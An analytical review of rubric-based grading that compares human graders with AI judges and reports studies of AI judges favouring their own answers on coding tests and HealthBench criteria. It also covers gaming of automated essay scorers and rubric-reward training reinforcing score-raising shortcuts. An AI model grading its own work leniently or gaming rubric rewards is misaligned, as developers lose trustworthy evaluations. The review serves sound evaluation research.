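Education researchers have spent much more effort on reliability, meaning whether different graders give the same work the same score, and the evidence that rubrics help with this is fairly good. In a 2007 review quoted in *What Is a Rubric?*, Jonsson and Svingby concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially when the rubrics are analytic and topic-specific and graders also get training or sample answers. *A review of rubric use in higher education* likewise finds that rubrics tend to lead graders to interpret students' work in relatively similar ways.

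Rezaei and Lovorn had people grade the same essay with and without a rubric and found that spelling and grammar swayed the graders. They concluded that a rubric probably won't make grading more reliable or valid without training graders to use it. It is also unclear whether analytic grading produces more agreement than holistic grading. *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring* (Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, 2012) cites two studies in which holistic scores were more reliable and one in which analytic scores were.

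Even trained graders with rubrics often disagree. In a study by Lai and colleagues at Pearson, a large testing company, graders had to pass a qualifying test before scoring essays on a scale from 0 to 3. Two graders gave an essay exactly the same score between 52 and 61 percent of the time, depending on what they were scoring.

Even high reliability wouldn't rule out favoritism. If every teacher took half a point off a story when the name suggested a Black author, their grades could agree perfectly and still be biased. The same is true of a panel of AI judges with a shared preference.

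### When separate criteria collapse into one impression

The ten scores from a ten-criterion rubric may not be separate measurements, because a grader who likes an essay may score it well on everything, including things it does badly. Psychologists have called this the halo effect since Edward Thorndike described it in 1920. Eckes and Jin (2022) explain that it typically arises when one grader gives several scores to the same piece of work, as analytic rubrics require.

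The halo effect is hard to measure because good writers tend to be good at several things. If essays with strong organization also get high scores for voice, the grader may be showing a halo effect or may be right. Lai and colleagues addressed this problem by having different people score different criteria. They gave 2,000 essays by seventh-grade students to six groups of about 40 graders. Four groups scored one criterion each: development of ideas, organization, voice, or conventions such as spelling and punctuation. A fifth group scored all four criteria, and a sixth gave one holistic score. Two graders from each group read every essay, and the researchers added their scores.

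When different people scored the criteria, one person's impression couldn't affect several scores. The table shows the correlation between scores for each pair of criteria under the two arrangements.

| Pair of criteria | Different graders for each criterion | Same graders for all four |
|---|---|---|
| Development and organization | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Development and voice | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Organization and voice | 0.63 | 0.75 |
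| Development and conventions | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Organization and conventions | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Voice and conventions | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Every correlation is higher when the same people score everything. Lai and colleagues estimate that the halo effect may account for 16 to 24 percent of the correlations in the right-hand column. Organization scores from the group that graded everything also correlated more strongly with that group's development scores (0.73) than with the specialists' organization scores (0.65). So what an organization score measured depended partly on what else the grader was scoring.

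Pearson didn't assign the graders to groups at random, and the groups differed in age. In the group that scored development, 85 percent were under 60, compared with 40 percent in the group that scored everything. But the groups had similar rates of agreement, and it's hard to see how age alone would raise all six correlations.

The correlations in the left-hand column are far from zero, even though no grader scored two criteria. Lai and colleagues fitted a statistical model that splits each score into a part for the criterion and a part for the scoring method. They found a large shared part among the specialists too, nearly the same as the one in the other group, with a correlation of 0.91. They call this odd and suggest that other aspects of an essay may influence even a grader who scores only one. A simpler possibility is that the shared part is mostly the essay's real overall quality,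 which the model cannot separate from a grader's general impression of it. Either way, giving each criterion to a different grader reduced the overlap but did not produce four distinct measurements. Lai and colleagues thought the scores could distinguish at most two things, conventions and everything else.

The rubric's layout may add to the problem. Most rubrics are grids, with a row for each criterion and a column for each level of quality. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) studied one such grid in a large narrative writing testing program and concluded that its design produced scoring patterns that researchers would usually attribute to a halo effect. One possible explanation is that a grader who has put an essay in the third column for two criteria may keep choosing that column for the rest. The grid makes this easy by giving every criterion the same number of levels, even if graders can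 distinguish only two levels of one criterion and six of another.

All this weakens the main statistical argument for long rubrics, which is that mistakes on individual criteria cancel out. Suppose an answer gets a score on each of $n$ criteria, each score contains an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors on any two criteria have a correlation of $\rho$. The error in the average score then has a standard deviation of

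$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

With ten criteria and independent errors ($\rho = 0$), the error in the average score is about 0.32σ, so averaging removes about two-thirds of the error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.74σ, and increasing the number of criteria to fifty only reduces it to 0.71σ. Favoritism doesn't average out at all. A grader who gives a favorite student an extra 0.3 points on every criterion raises the student's average by 0.3 points, however long the rubric is.

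### Students grading their own work

A student grading her own essay is probably the closest human equivalent of an AI judge scoring its own answer. Researchers have often assumed that rubrics help students do this accurately. But they have paid much less attention to why rubrics work than to whether rubrics improve students' work, as Krebs, Waldeyer and colleagues point out in *Do Rubrics Enhance Self-Assessment Accuracy?*

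One controlled experiment supports the assumption. Ninety-three high school students wrote scientific abstracts and judged their quality, some with a rubric and some without. The students with the rubric judged more accurately and with less bias, and they found the task less mentally demanding. A student can be inaccurate without being biased on average, for example by overrating one abstract by two points and underrating another by two points.

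This is encouraging, but the rubric may have just made generous graders stricter about everyone's work. To check, researchers would need to have the students grade other people's abstracts too, with and without the rubric.

It also isn't clear that people generally overrate their own work. In another study, most university students scored their own essays slightly lower than their instructor did. The better students tended to underrate themselves and the weaker ones to overrate themselves. Some of that pattern is to be expected because the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated, so an essay that the instructor scored unusually high would usually get a more ordinary score from the student. But the students seldom blamed the criteria for their mistakes. The better ones blamed pessimism about themselves, and the weaker ones blamed optimism and overconfidence. Clearer criteria probably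 wouldn't do much about either.

### Teachers grading their own school's exams

New York's Regents exams provide a much larger sample and much higher stakes. High school students must pass them in five core subjects to graduate, and for years teachers at the student's own school graded them. This is closer to family preference than to self-preference, because the teachers hadn't written the answers but had ties to the students who had.

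The graders also had detailed criteria. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, by Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, describes how the state sent schools answer keys for the multiple-choice questions and instructions for grading each open question. Two teachers independently scored every essay from one to four, and a third stepped in if their scores differed by more than a point. A chart then converted the total to a scale from 0 to 100, on which the main passing scores were 55 and 65.

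Even so, teachers raised failing scores to the passing mark of 65. *Stanford study reveals why teachers inflated test scores on New York exam* (Andrews, 2016) reports that students were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 on the English exam, and fourteen times as likely on the history exam.

To estimate how many scores teachers had raised, Dee and colleagues used 1.6 million exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. They fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of scores, ignoring the scores around each cutoff, and used it to predict how many exams should have received each score. If $\hat F_s$ is the predicted share of exams with score $s$ and $F_s$ is the actual share, the estimate for one cutoff is

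$$\hat\beta = \frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_{s\ \text{just below}} (\hat F_s - F_s) + \sum_{s\ \text{at or just above}} (F_s - \hat F_s)\right]$$

The first sum counts the exams missing from just below the cutoff, and the second counts the extra ones at or just above it. For example, if the curve predicts 1,000 exams with scores from 60 to 64 but there are only 560, and there are 440 more than it predicts at or just above 65, teachers probably raised about 440 scores.

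By this estimate, teachers raised about 6 percent of all scores on the core exams and 44 percent of scores close enough to a cutoff for a small change to matter. They did it more often in English and social studies than in math and science, where multiple-choice questions count for more. A 2001 chemistry test, the only exam made up entirely of multiple-choice questions, had less inflation than similar exams, but still some. Extra points are easier to justify on an essay, where a single point could move a student's score from 63 to 67.

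In February 2011, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exposé. That May, the state told schools to stop re-scoring exams that fell just short of the passing score of 65. It had previously required schools to re-score math and science exams with scores from 60 to 64. New York City sent exams from some schools to outside graders in 2012, and from all its high schools in 2013. The table shows the share of scores near the cutoff that teachers raised each June.

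| June | Grading rules | Schools with outside grading in June 2012 | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school, re-scoring allowed | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011 | Own school, no re-scoring | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012 | Outside graders for the first group only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013 | Outside graders for everyone | None detectable | None detectable |

The rubric can't explain the decline, because schools had scoring instructions throughout. Most of the drop came after the state banned re-scoring, while teachers were still grading their own school's exams. The exposé probably helped too, since teachers now knew that someone was examining their scores. Switching to outside graders then removed nearly all the remaining inflation. The best evidence for this is from 2012, when inflation disappeared in the schools with outside graders and hardly changed in the others. Dee and colleagues caution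 that they never observed outside grading without the re-scoring ban, so they can't say whether outside grading would have been enough by itself.

Their method detects scores that teachers raised to reach a cutoff, but it wouldn't detect a school giving every student three extra points, because the whole curve would shift without changing shape. The end of inflation at the cutoff therefore doesn't prove that school graders had become generally as strict as outside graders.

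Teachers seem to have inflated scores mostly to spare students the consequences of barely failing, as Dee and colleagues conclude. Inflation was already common before the state and city began to hold schools accountable for their results. A program that paid schools up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets did not increase it either. Participating schools raised 41 percent of near-miss scores, compared with 44 percent in the comparison schools. Some groups of teachers inflated scores much more than others, and a school's habits in a subject persisted mainly where the same teachers stayed.

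### Do rubrics teach students to write for the rubric?

Rubrics also affect students. Teachers often hand them out so that students can work toward the criteria, but some education researchers think that doing so makes the students' work worse.

*Using rubrics for formative purposes* (Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues, 2025) summarizes D. Royce Sadler's objections to rubrics. Sadler argues that nobody can break a judgment of quality down into a list, because even a carefully chosen list will leave out some of what a good reader responds to, and that grading by parts loses sight of the whole. He would have graders name their criteria as they come up in each piece of work. He also doubts that students can learn what quality is from written descriptions, and thinks they need practice in judging real work.

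Harry Torrance argues that explicit criteria affect students' motivation by turning their attention from learning to "criteria compliance," in which they do what the list asks and think less for themselves. According to *What Is a Rubric?*, Alfie Kohn similarly argues that students will neglect any skill the criteria don't mention. Linda Mabry had raised a similar worry about state writing tests in her 1999 article *Writing to the Rubric*. Ellison's *A Systematic Review of Rubric Types and Their Influence on Marking* still lists strategic compliance among the standard criticisms of rubrics.

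Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, examined the evidence behind these criticisms and found that several critics relied on anecdotes or their own experience. Many also assumed that teachers use rubrics only for high-stakes tests or final grades, though teachers can also use them to give feedback on drafts. Panadero and Jonsson want researchers to test the possible harms instead of arguing about them.

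The evidence for the benefits is better. Jonsson and colleagues describe a 2023 meta-analysis in which students who used rubrics outperformed comparison groups by 0.45 standard deviations. In studies that measured students before and after, the gain was 0.38, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.75. Results varied widely between studies, and none of eleven likely factors, including the number of criteria, reliably explained the differences between the rubric and comparison groups. Jonsson and colleagues also looked closely at 15 of the better studies. In the successful ones, teachers explained the rubric and how to use it, and students produced something, got feedback or assessed it themselves, and then revised it.

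This is a reasonable answer to the claim that rubrics generally hurt students, but a weaker one to the complaint about compliance. If researchers score essays with the same rubric they gave the students, Torrance would also predict higher scores. To find out whether the essays got better, researchers would have to grade them on qualities the rubric left out, or ask readers who had never seen it which essays they preferred. Jonsson and colleagues themselves say that our picture of the possible harms is limited and incomplete, and we can't conclude much from a lack of evidence for harm if few people have looked for it.

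Tests of computer graders show more directly that people can game a fixed scoring system. Long before chatbots, testing companies used programs that estimated an essay's grade from features such as its vocabulary and sentence structure. In *Stumping E-Rater*, a 2001 experiment by Powers, Burstein and colleagues, writing experts learned how one of these programs worked and tried to write essays that it would misgrade. The program's scores for many of these essays differed from those of trained human readers, and the experts found it easier to get scores that were too high than scores that were too low. One expert got an inflated score by repeating the same paragraphs dozens of times. In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, presented a program called BABEL that turned a few keywords into grammatical nonsense. A commercial essay scorer gave one of its essays 5.4 points out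 of 6.

A modern language model would presumably notice that an essay was gibberish or kept repeating itself, so these tricks are out of date. The experts exploited a gap between the features the program counted and the quality readers cared about. A rubric has the same kind of gap whenever it omits something important, even if the judge applies every criterion correctly.

### Which findings could apply to AI judges

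Quinn's result could apply partly to AI judges. He suggests that it applies best where graders don't know the author but can pick up clues, as when they score anonymous essays. An AI judge reading an unlabeled answer in its own style is in a similar position. A criterion about one specific feature of the text should give the judge less room to favor that style. But it wouldn't stop the judge from repeating its own misreadings when it grades. Quinn's teachers couldn't have this problem because they hadn't written the story.

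The risk from re-scoring is more certain, because part of it is arithmetic. Suppose an unbiased judge wrongly passes 10 percent of the criteria that an answer fails. If a developer rechecks only the failures and keeps any new pass, the rate of false passes rises to 19 percent. Teachers in New York were deliberately aiming for the cutoff, and Dee and colleagues show that random grading errors can't explain the pattern of scores. But one-sided rechecking inflates grades whether or not the grader intends it. A developer that rechecks only its own model's failures therefore gives that model an advantage, even with a neutral judge.

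The formula for correlated errors holds for any grader, but the cause of the correlation may differ. When an AI judge gives all its verdicts in one response, it generates the later ones with the earlier ones in its context. Asking about each criterion separately, as HealthBench does, removes this source of correlation. But the judge still reads the whole answer each time, much as Pearson's specialists did, so a general impression could still affect its verdicts.

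Human graders' motives are much harder to apply to AI models. New York's teachers felt sorry for students who had narrowly failed, and students who grade themselves can be modest or overconfident. Researchers shouldn't assume that a model favors its own answers for similar reasons, and a remedy that works on people's motives, such as the threat of exposure, may have no effect on a model.

The human evidence on criteria compliance may be too reassuring when applied to AI models. A student sees a rubric a few times, usually with a teacher who explains its purpose and can tell when an essay is formulaic. A model that learns from rubric rewards may produce many thousands of answers, and training reinforces whatever raised the score, including things no teacher would accept from a student.

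## Tests of AI judges criterion by criterion

In Quinn's experiment, the gap between the two names disappeared once the teachers had a specific question to answer. Pombal and colleagues tested whether specific questions also keep AI judges from favoring their own answers. They used twelve models from 2025: three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, two Llama 4 models from Meta (Scout and Maverick), three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered every question and then graded all twelve models' answers, one criterion at a time. The grading prompts didn't identify which model had written an answer.

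The table shows each judge's false-pass ratio, which is how often it wrongly passes its own failures divided by how often it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. The 95 percent confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Judge | Formatting instructions (IFEval) | Software tests (LiveCodeBench) | Medical criteria (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B | 1.03 [1.00, 1.06] | 1.54 [1.38, 1.73] | 1.16 [1.14, 1.17] |
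| Gemma 12B | 1.03 [0.95, 1.11] | 0.97 [0.93, 1.01] | 1.03 [1.01, 1.05] |
| Gemma 27B | 1.08 [1.02, 1.14] | 1.03 [0.97, 1.08] | 1.10 [1.08, 1.12] |
| Llama Scout | 1.05 [0.91, 1.20] | 1.17 [1.14, 1.20] | 0.80 [0.79, 0.82] |
| Llama Maverick | 1.12 [0.98, 1.27] | 1.34 [1.30, 1.38] | 0.71 [0.69, 0.73] |
| Qwen 4B | 1.06 [0.92, 1.20] | 2.21 [2.03, 2.42] | 0.96 [0.95, 0.98] |
| Qwen 30B | 1.05 [0.93, 1.15] | 1.08 [0.99, 1.18] | 1.06 [1.04, 1.08] |
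| Qwen 235B | 1.30 [1.11, 1.48] | 0.83 [0.62, 1.07] | 1.12 [1.07, 1.18] |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 [0.81, 1.85] | 5.97 [4.91, 7.18] | 1.00 [0.94, 1.06] |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 [0.48, 2.53] | 20.15 [16.57, 24.58] | 1.54 [1.44, 1.64] |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 [0.88, 1.44] | 1.71 [1.57, 1.85] | 0.90 [0.86, 0.93] |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 [0.64, 1.32] | 1.78 [1.58, 1.99] | 0.93 [0.86, 1.01] |

### Criteria that a program can check

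On the formatting instructions, eleven of the twelve ratios are above 1, but only those of Gemma 27B and Qwen 235B are clearly above it. The models seldom broke the instructions, so there were few failures to count. GPT-5 broke 32 and, as a judge, wrongly passed seven of them (22 percent), compared with about 15 percent of other models' failures. If it had caught two more of its own failures, its ratio would have been 1.05 instead of 1.47.

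Some judges also passed almost everything. Gemma 4B wrongly passed 141 of its own 143 failures and 96 percent of other models', so its ratio couldn't have exceeded 1.04 even if it had passed all of its own. Its accuracy was 89 percent, but a judge that passed every criterion would have done just as well, because the models had followed about 90 percent of the instructions. We can learn very little about favoritism from a ratio near 1 when the judge is this lenient.

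The software tests give clearer results, because the twelve models' programs failed more than 18,000 of them. Here the judge has to work out whether a program would pass a particular test. Eight judges clearly favored their own programs, GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B by far the most. Gemma 12B and Qwen 235B have ratios below 1, but both intervals include 1.

Most judges also favored programs by related models. GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to pass GPT-oss-120B's failures as those of unrelated models. GPT-oss-120B was 8.95 times as likely to pass GPT-5's failures as those of unrelated models, a higher ratio than for its own. Self-preference alone can't explain why it was more lenient with GPT-5's programs than with its own. GPT-5 writes better programs, so its rare failures may be harder to spot.

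### How a judge with 97 percent accuracy can have a ratio of 20

GPT-5 got 97 percent of its verdicts on the software tests right. Its own programs failed 337 tests, and it wrongly marked 128 of those (38 percent) as passed. Programs by the ten unrelated models failed 17,722 tests, and it wrongly marked 252 as passed. Its false-pass rate averaged 1.9 percent across those ten models, one-twentieth of the rate for its own programs.

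The 337 failures are a tiny part of GPT-5's nearly 70,000 verdicts. If GPT-5 had wrongly passed all 337, its accuracy would have fallen by only 0.3 percentage points. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how a judge treats its own answers.

The bias raises GPT-5's apparent pass rate by only about 2 points, despite its high ratio. GPT-5 passed 128 of its own failures, and would have passed about 6 if it had treated them like those of unrelated models. Llama Maverick has a ratio of only 1.34, but it passed 78 percent of its own 2,095 failures and 58 percent of unrelated models', which raises its apparent pass rate by about 7 points.

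### Failures that are hard to spot

To check whether GPT-5's failures were just harder to judge, Pombal and colleagues measured each program's difficulty by the average accuracy of all twelve judges on it. By this measure, strong models' failures are harder to judge. About 65 percent of GPT-5's failed tests came from programs on which the judges averaged below 70 percent accuracy, compared with 19 percent of Gemma 4B's. The researchers then recalculated the ratios within groups of similarly difficult programs. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the ratios should be close to 1 in every group.

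| Judges' average accuracy | GPT-5 | GPT-oss-120B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All programs | 20.15 | 5.97 | 1.78 | 0.83 |
| 50–60% | 13.74 [9.94, 19.29] | 1.13 [0.59, 1.84] | 1.86 [1.56, 2.14] | 0.78 [0.40, 1.23] |
| 60–70% | 14.66 [8.94, 21.48] | 1.98 [0.83, 3.24] | 1.33 [1.11, 1.60] | 0.93 [0.58, 1.38] |
| 70–80% | 7.36 [1.50, 15.55] | 3.98 [1.48, 7.33] | 2.06 [1.45, 2.89] | 0.25 [0.06, 0.61] |
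| 80–90% | 0.00 | 7.35 [1.34, 21.10] | 2.76 [0.89, 5.22] | 2.28 [0.79, 4.49] |

GPT-5's ratio stays well above 1 in three of the four groups. In the fourth, which has the easiest programs, the ratio is zero because GPT-5 caught all of its own failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio hardly changes. The evidence of self-preference is weaker for GPT-oss-120B, whose ratio isn't clearly above 1 in either of the two harder groups. However, its ratio was 8.36 on another 29, even harder programs.

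This control is fairly rough. A program that is hard for weaker judges may be easy for GPT-5. The average also includes the tests a program passes, so a program can count as easy even if its one bug is subtle.

A stricter version uses only tests that two models' programs both failed, which makes it similar to the stand-in method of Roytburg and colleagues. GPT-5 still showed a large bias toward its own programs. On 209 such tests, it was 5.5 times as likely to pass its own program as Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The figure was 7.1 for the comparison with GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 for Qwen 235B, and the lowest of the three intervals starts at 3.07.

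It's less clear that this shows GPT-5 prefers its own writing. Two programs can fail the same test because of different bugs, and GPT-5's bug may come from a misunderstanding of the problem that it repeats when it grades. Researchers could measure how much of GPT-5's excess comes from such misunderstandings by putting its bugs into other models' programs and having it grade those. Under either explanation, the inflation is the same for a developer who relies on the score.

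### HealthBench scores

On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts with the majority vote of Gemma 27B, Llama Maverick, Qwen 235B, GPT-oss-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. By this standard, six of the twelve judges clearly favor their own answers and four clearly disfavor them. GPT-5 again has the highest ratio. It wrongly passed its own answers on 8.3 percent of the criteria they failed, compared with 5.4 percent for unrelated models' answers. For Llama Maverick, the rates were 17 percent for its own answers and 24 percent for unrelated models'. In a regression that pools all twelve judges, these opposite tendencies cancel out, leaving no overall self-preference.

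The researchers also calculated how far each judge's total scores differed from the reference scores. To remove general leniency, they subtracted the judge's average difference across all twelve models. After this adjustment, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of 4.6 points out of 100, Gemma 4B a bonus of 10.9, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a bonus of 1.5. But Gemma 12B marked itself down by 2.1 points and GPT-oss-120B by 1.1, and the figures for Llama Maverick and Qwen 235B were indistinguishable from zero.

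Distortions of this size can change a ranking completely. GPT-5 leads Gemma 4B by 23.5 points in the reference scores. When Gemma 4B is the judge, it lowers GPT-5's score by 12.5 points and raises its own by 10.9, which nearly eliminates the lead.

Not all of that is self-preference, because subtracting a judge's average doesn't fully remove leniency. Suppose a judge wrongly passes half of the criteria that answers fail, whoever wrote them. A model that meets 40 percent of the criteria then gains 30 points, and one that meets 70 percent gains 15. After subtracting the average gain of 22.5 points, the weaker model has a bonus of 7.5 points and the stronger one a penalty of 7.5, even though the judge favors neither.

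Gemma 4B is one of the weaker models, and as a judge it passed about half of all models' failures. Four lenient judges from the Llama and Qwen families gave it bonuses of 3 to 5 points, so its self-preference is probably well below 10.9 points. GPT-5 benefits from being a strict judge, since strictness widens the gap between strong and weak models. The two Claude judges gave GPT-5 bonuses of 1.0 and 1.9 points, which suggests that its real self-preference is closer to 3 points than to 4.6.

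Comparing each judge only with models of similar quality reduces this problem and changes several of the ratios. GPT-5's ratio falls from 1.54 to 1.38, while Gemma 4B's rises from 1.16 to 1.35. Qwen 235B's falls from 1.12 to 0.95, so its apparent self-preference disappears. Claude Haiku 4.5's rises from 0.90 to 1.13, so it now seems to favor itself. Only GPT-5 and Gemma 4B show evidence of a sizable bias both with and without this adjustment.

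### The trouble with a majority vote

All the HealthBench figures depend on the majority vote of five judges, including GPT-oss-120B's votes on its own answers. If GPT-oss-120B wrongly marks a criterion as met and two other judges agree, the majority counts it as met and the error isn't recorded. When Pombal and colleagues left each judge's family out of the vote, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67. The other ten ratios moved by 0.02 or less. GPT-oss-120B had apparently looked neutral only because its own votes counted toward the majority it was measured against.

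Leaving out relatives doesn't help if unrelated models make the same mistakes. The earlier formula for correlated errors shows how much this matters. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, their combined vote is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and using judges from different families did not eliminate the shared errors. With correlations in this range, a panel of five is worth only two or three independent judges.

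Physicians' verdicts would avoid the models' shared errors, but they are noisy too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged the same answer on the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. GPT-4.1, HealthBench's standard judge, agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. A judge could therefore often differ from a particular physician without being biased.

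### Judges checked against experts and answer keys

Human verdicts are more reliable when the criteria are more specific. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had 38 specialists in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting write tasks requiring reports of several pages, with 15 to 60 criteria per task. The specialists then graded reports by OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1. Other specialists regraded a sample, and their agreement was 0.91 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

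Wang and colleagues compared the share of criteria that each AI judge marked as met with the share that the specialists did. At its highest reasoning setting, o3 overcredited its own reports by 2.0 percentage points, R1's by 0.5 and Grok 4's by 0.8, so it favored itself by a little over a point. Grok 4 graded R1's reports more generously than its own. R1 was too strict on all three models' reports, by 9.3 points on its own and by 8.8 and 11.6 on the others. GPT-5 favored o3, a model from the same developer, by about 2 points.

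Even these small differences may overstate the bias. Llama 3.1 405B, which has no connection to OpenAI, also overcredited o3 more than the other two, so o3's reports may have features that mislead judges in general.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found no preference among judges for answers from their own model family. Six configurations of GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 24 open questions from Taiwanese exams and graded one another's answers. Most of the rubrics contained the official answer. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6 percent of the variation in scores, and differences in the judges' general leniency for 0.2 percent. Favoritism would show up in the remaining 4.3 percent, where a judge's score depends on whose answer it is grading, which leaves little room for a large bias, at least on these questions.

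Results on broad criteria are less reassuring, even with newer models. In a study by Ansari and colleagues, judges scored medical answers from 0 to 5 on criteria such as "clinical utility" and "completeness." Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own answers 0.67 points higher than outside judges did, while GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own 0.75 points lower. Yet Terra ranked its own answers 2.2 places higher than outside judges did, so it probably scores all models harshly. In a second experiment, with simulated consultations, the researchers put every judge's scores on a common scale, and the average self-preference was positive. They had not finished comparing the judges with physicians.

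### Which criteria leave room for favoritism

Pombal and colleagues used their HealthBench regression to find out which kinds of criteria increase self-preference. The regression covers 211,872 verdicts on criteria that the answers had failed, according to the majority vote. An odds ratio above 1 means that a feature makes a judge more lenient with its own answers, beyond any effect on its leniency in general. The table shows some of the results.

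| Feature of the criterion | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Theme: fitting the language to the user's expertise | 6.53 | 1.13–37.7 |
| Theme: emergency referrals | 2.15 | 1.18–3.92 |
| Theme: global health | 2.14 | 1.11–4.12 |
| Theme: depth of response | 1.51 | 1.12–2.04 |
| Theme: responding under uncertainty | 1.12 | 0.84–1.48 |
| Negative points | 1.08 | 1.01–1.16 |
| Axis: communication quality | 0.97 | 0.83–1.13 |
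| Axis: instruction following | 0.95 | 0.80–1.12 |

The comparison groups are criteria with no theme label, positive criteria, and criteria on the accuracy axis. An odds ratio of 2.15 would raise a judge's rate of wrongly passing its own failures from 10 percent to 19 percent, and a ratio of 1.08 would raise it from 10 percent to 10.7 percent.

The communication theme has by far the largest estimate, but also the least certain one. The interval runs from almost no effect to a rise from 10 to 81 percent, probably because few criteria in the sample had this label. HealthBench also has a separate axis for communication quality, which shows no extra self-preference.

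The result for emergency referrals is easier to trust and has a plausible explanation. These criteria often depend on how urgent the advice sounds. If an answer tells a patient with chest pain to "get this checked soon," a judge has to decide whether that counts as sending him to the emergency room. Zheng and colleagues, who developed the Chinese benchmark *ClinConsensus*, found that physicians' disagreements often involved answers that were broadly plausible but left emergency thresholds, limits on medication or follow-up plans implicit. A judge can fill such gaps in the answer's favor, and it may do so more readily for an answer it would have written itself.

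Negative criteria allow favoritism in a different way, because a judge that overlooks a fault raises the score, as in the warfarin example. But the measured effect on self-preference is tiny, so rewriting every negative criterion as a positive one would probably help very little.

The instruction-following axis has the lowest estimate, which makes sense because these criteria are often easy to verify. But no axis differs clearly from accuracy, and the length of the criterion doesn't matter. The method used to calculate the intervals tends to make them somewhat too narrow, so the results near 1 deserve the least confidence.

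### Disputed criteria and better wording

When Pombal and colleagues removed the criteria on which the twelve judges agreed least, average self-preference fell. They suggest using agreement to flag problematic criteria, but this method calls for caution, and they tested it only on the formatting instructions.

Part of the improvement follows from how the ratio is calculated. If every judge gave the same verdicts, all of them would be equally lenient with any given model, so the average ratio would be close to 1 even if many of the verdicts were wrong.

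Filtering out criteria on which judges disagree can also remove the wrong ones. On the formatting instructions, Gemma 4B wrongly passed nearly every failure and GPT-5 caught most, so the two judges disagreed on the failures that GPT-5 caught. A strict filter would drop many of these criteria and keep the ones that every judge wrongly passed. On HealthBench, it might remove many of the emergency criteria, which physicians gave some of the highest point values.

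Rewriting disputed criteria is probably better than dropping them. In the warfarin rubric, "uses language a layperson can follow" could become "explains or avoids terms such as *anticoagulant*." The criterion about asking a doctor could require the answer to say "before taking any ibuprofen," so a judge can't accept a vague reference to usual practice. An emergency criterion could name the symptom and the deadline.

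*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this approach. Three AI judges of very different ability graded 490 pairs of medical answers, each with one correct answer and one containing a plausible falsehood. The results depended heavily on the judge when the rubric was generic, but the gap between judges narrowed when the rubrics listed specific facts. When the researchers removed the fact-checking criteria, the share of hard pairs that ended in a tie rose from 3.6 to 39 percent. They didn't measure self-preference, but a rubric that supplies the facts should give a judge less chance to rely on its own mistaken beliefs. Such a rubric can still miss errors its writer didn't anticipate. Farrow and colleagues inserted clinically relevant errors into answers to HealthBench questions, and the scores often stayed the same.

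Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed more often about criteria that called for a value judgment, but the criteria's wording explained only about 1 percent of the variation in disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds that they would disagree. A benchmark writer may therefore reduce disagreement more by adding the patient's age and symptoms to the question than by refining the rubric.

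An unambiguous criterion can still be hard to check. GPT-5's ratio reached 20 on the software tests because the model had to work out what a program would do, even though each test had exactly one right verdict. Developers can avoid this problem by running the program instead of asking a model.

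## AI judging compared with and without a rubric

Three studies come close to testing whether a rubric makes an AI judge fairer to other models. Their results differ, mostly because each study varied something different. Pombal and colleagues found clearly more self-preference when judges chose between two answers than when they graded answers against criteria. Ansari and colleagues removed the criteria and saw almost no change. Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by nearly a third by telling judges to compare answers on five dimensions.

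| Study | What the researchers varied | What stayed the same | Effect on self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pombal and colleagues | The form of the verdict | The criteria | Worst in pairwise comparison, about level in rubric grading and direct assessment |
| Ansari and colleagues | Five broad criteria, present or absent | A free ranking of eight answers | +1.22 places with criteria, +1.26 without |
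| Yang and colleagues | Five named dimensions, present or absent | A choice between two answers | 31.5 percent lower on average in four judges |

None of these papers compared ordinary rubric grading, in which a formula turns separate verdicts into a score, with the same judges grading the same answers without any criteria.

### The same criteria in four formats

Pombal and colleagues compared judging formats on IFEval, a benchmark of formatting instructions that a program can check. A prompt might require at least 300 words and no commas. In the first format, the judge checked each instruction in a separate request. In the second, it checked the whole list at once. For direct assessment, it received the list and reported how many instructions the answer followed, such as "1/2." For pairwise comparison, it received the list and two answers, shown in both orders, and picked the answer that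 followed the list better or declared a tie.

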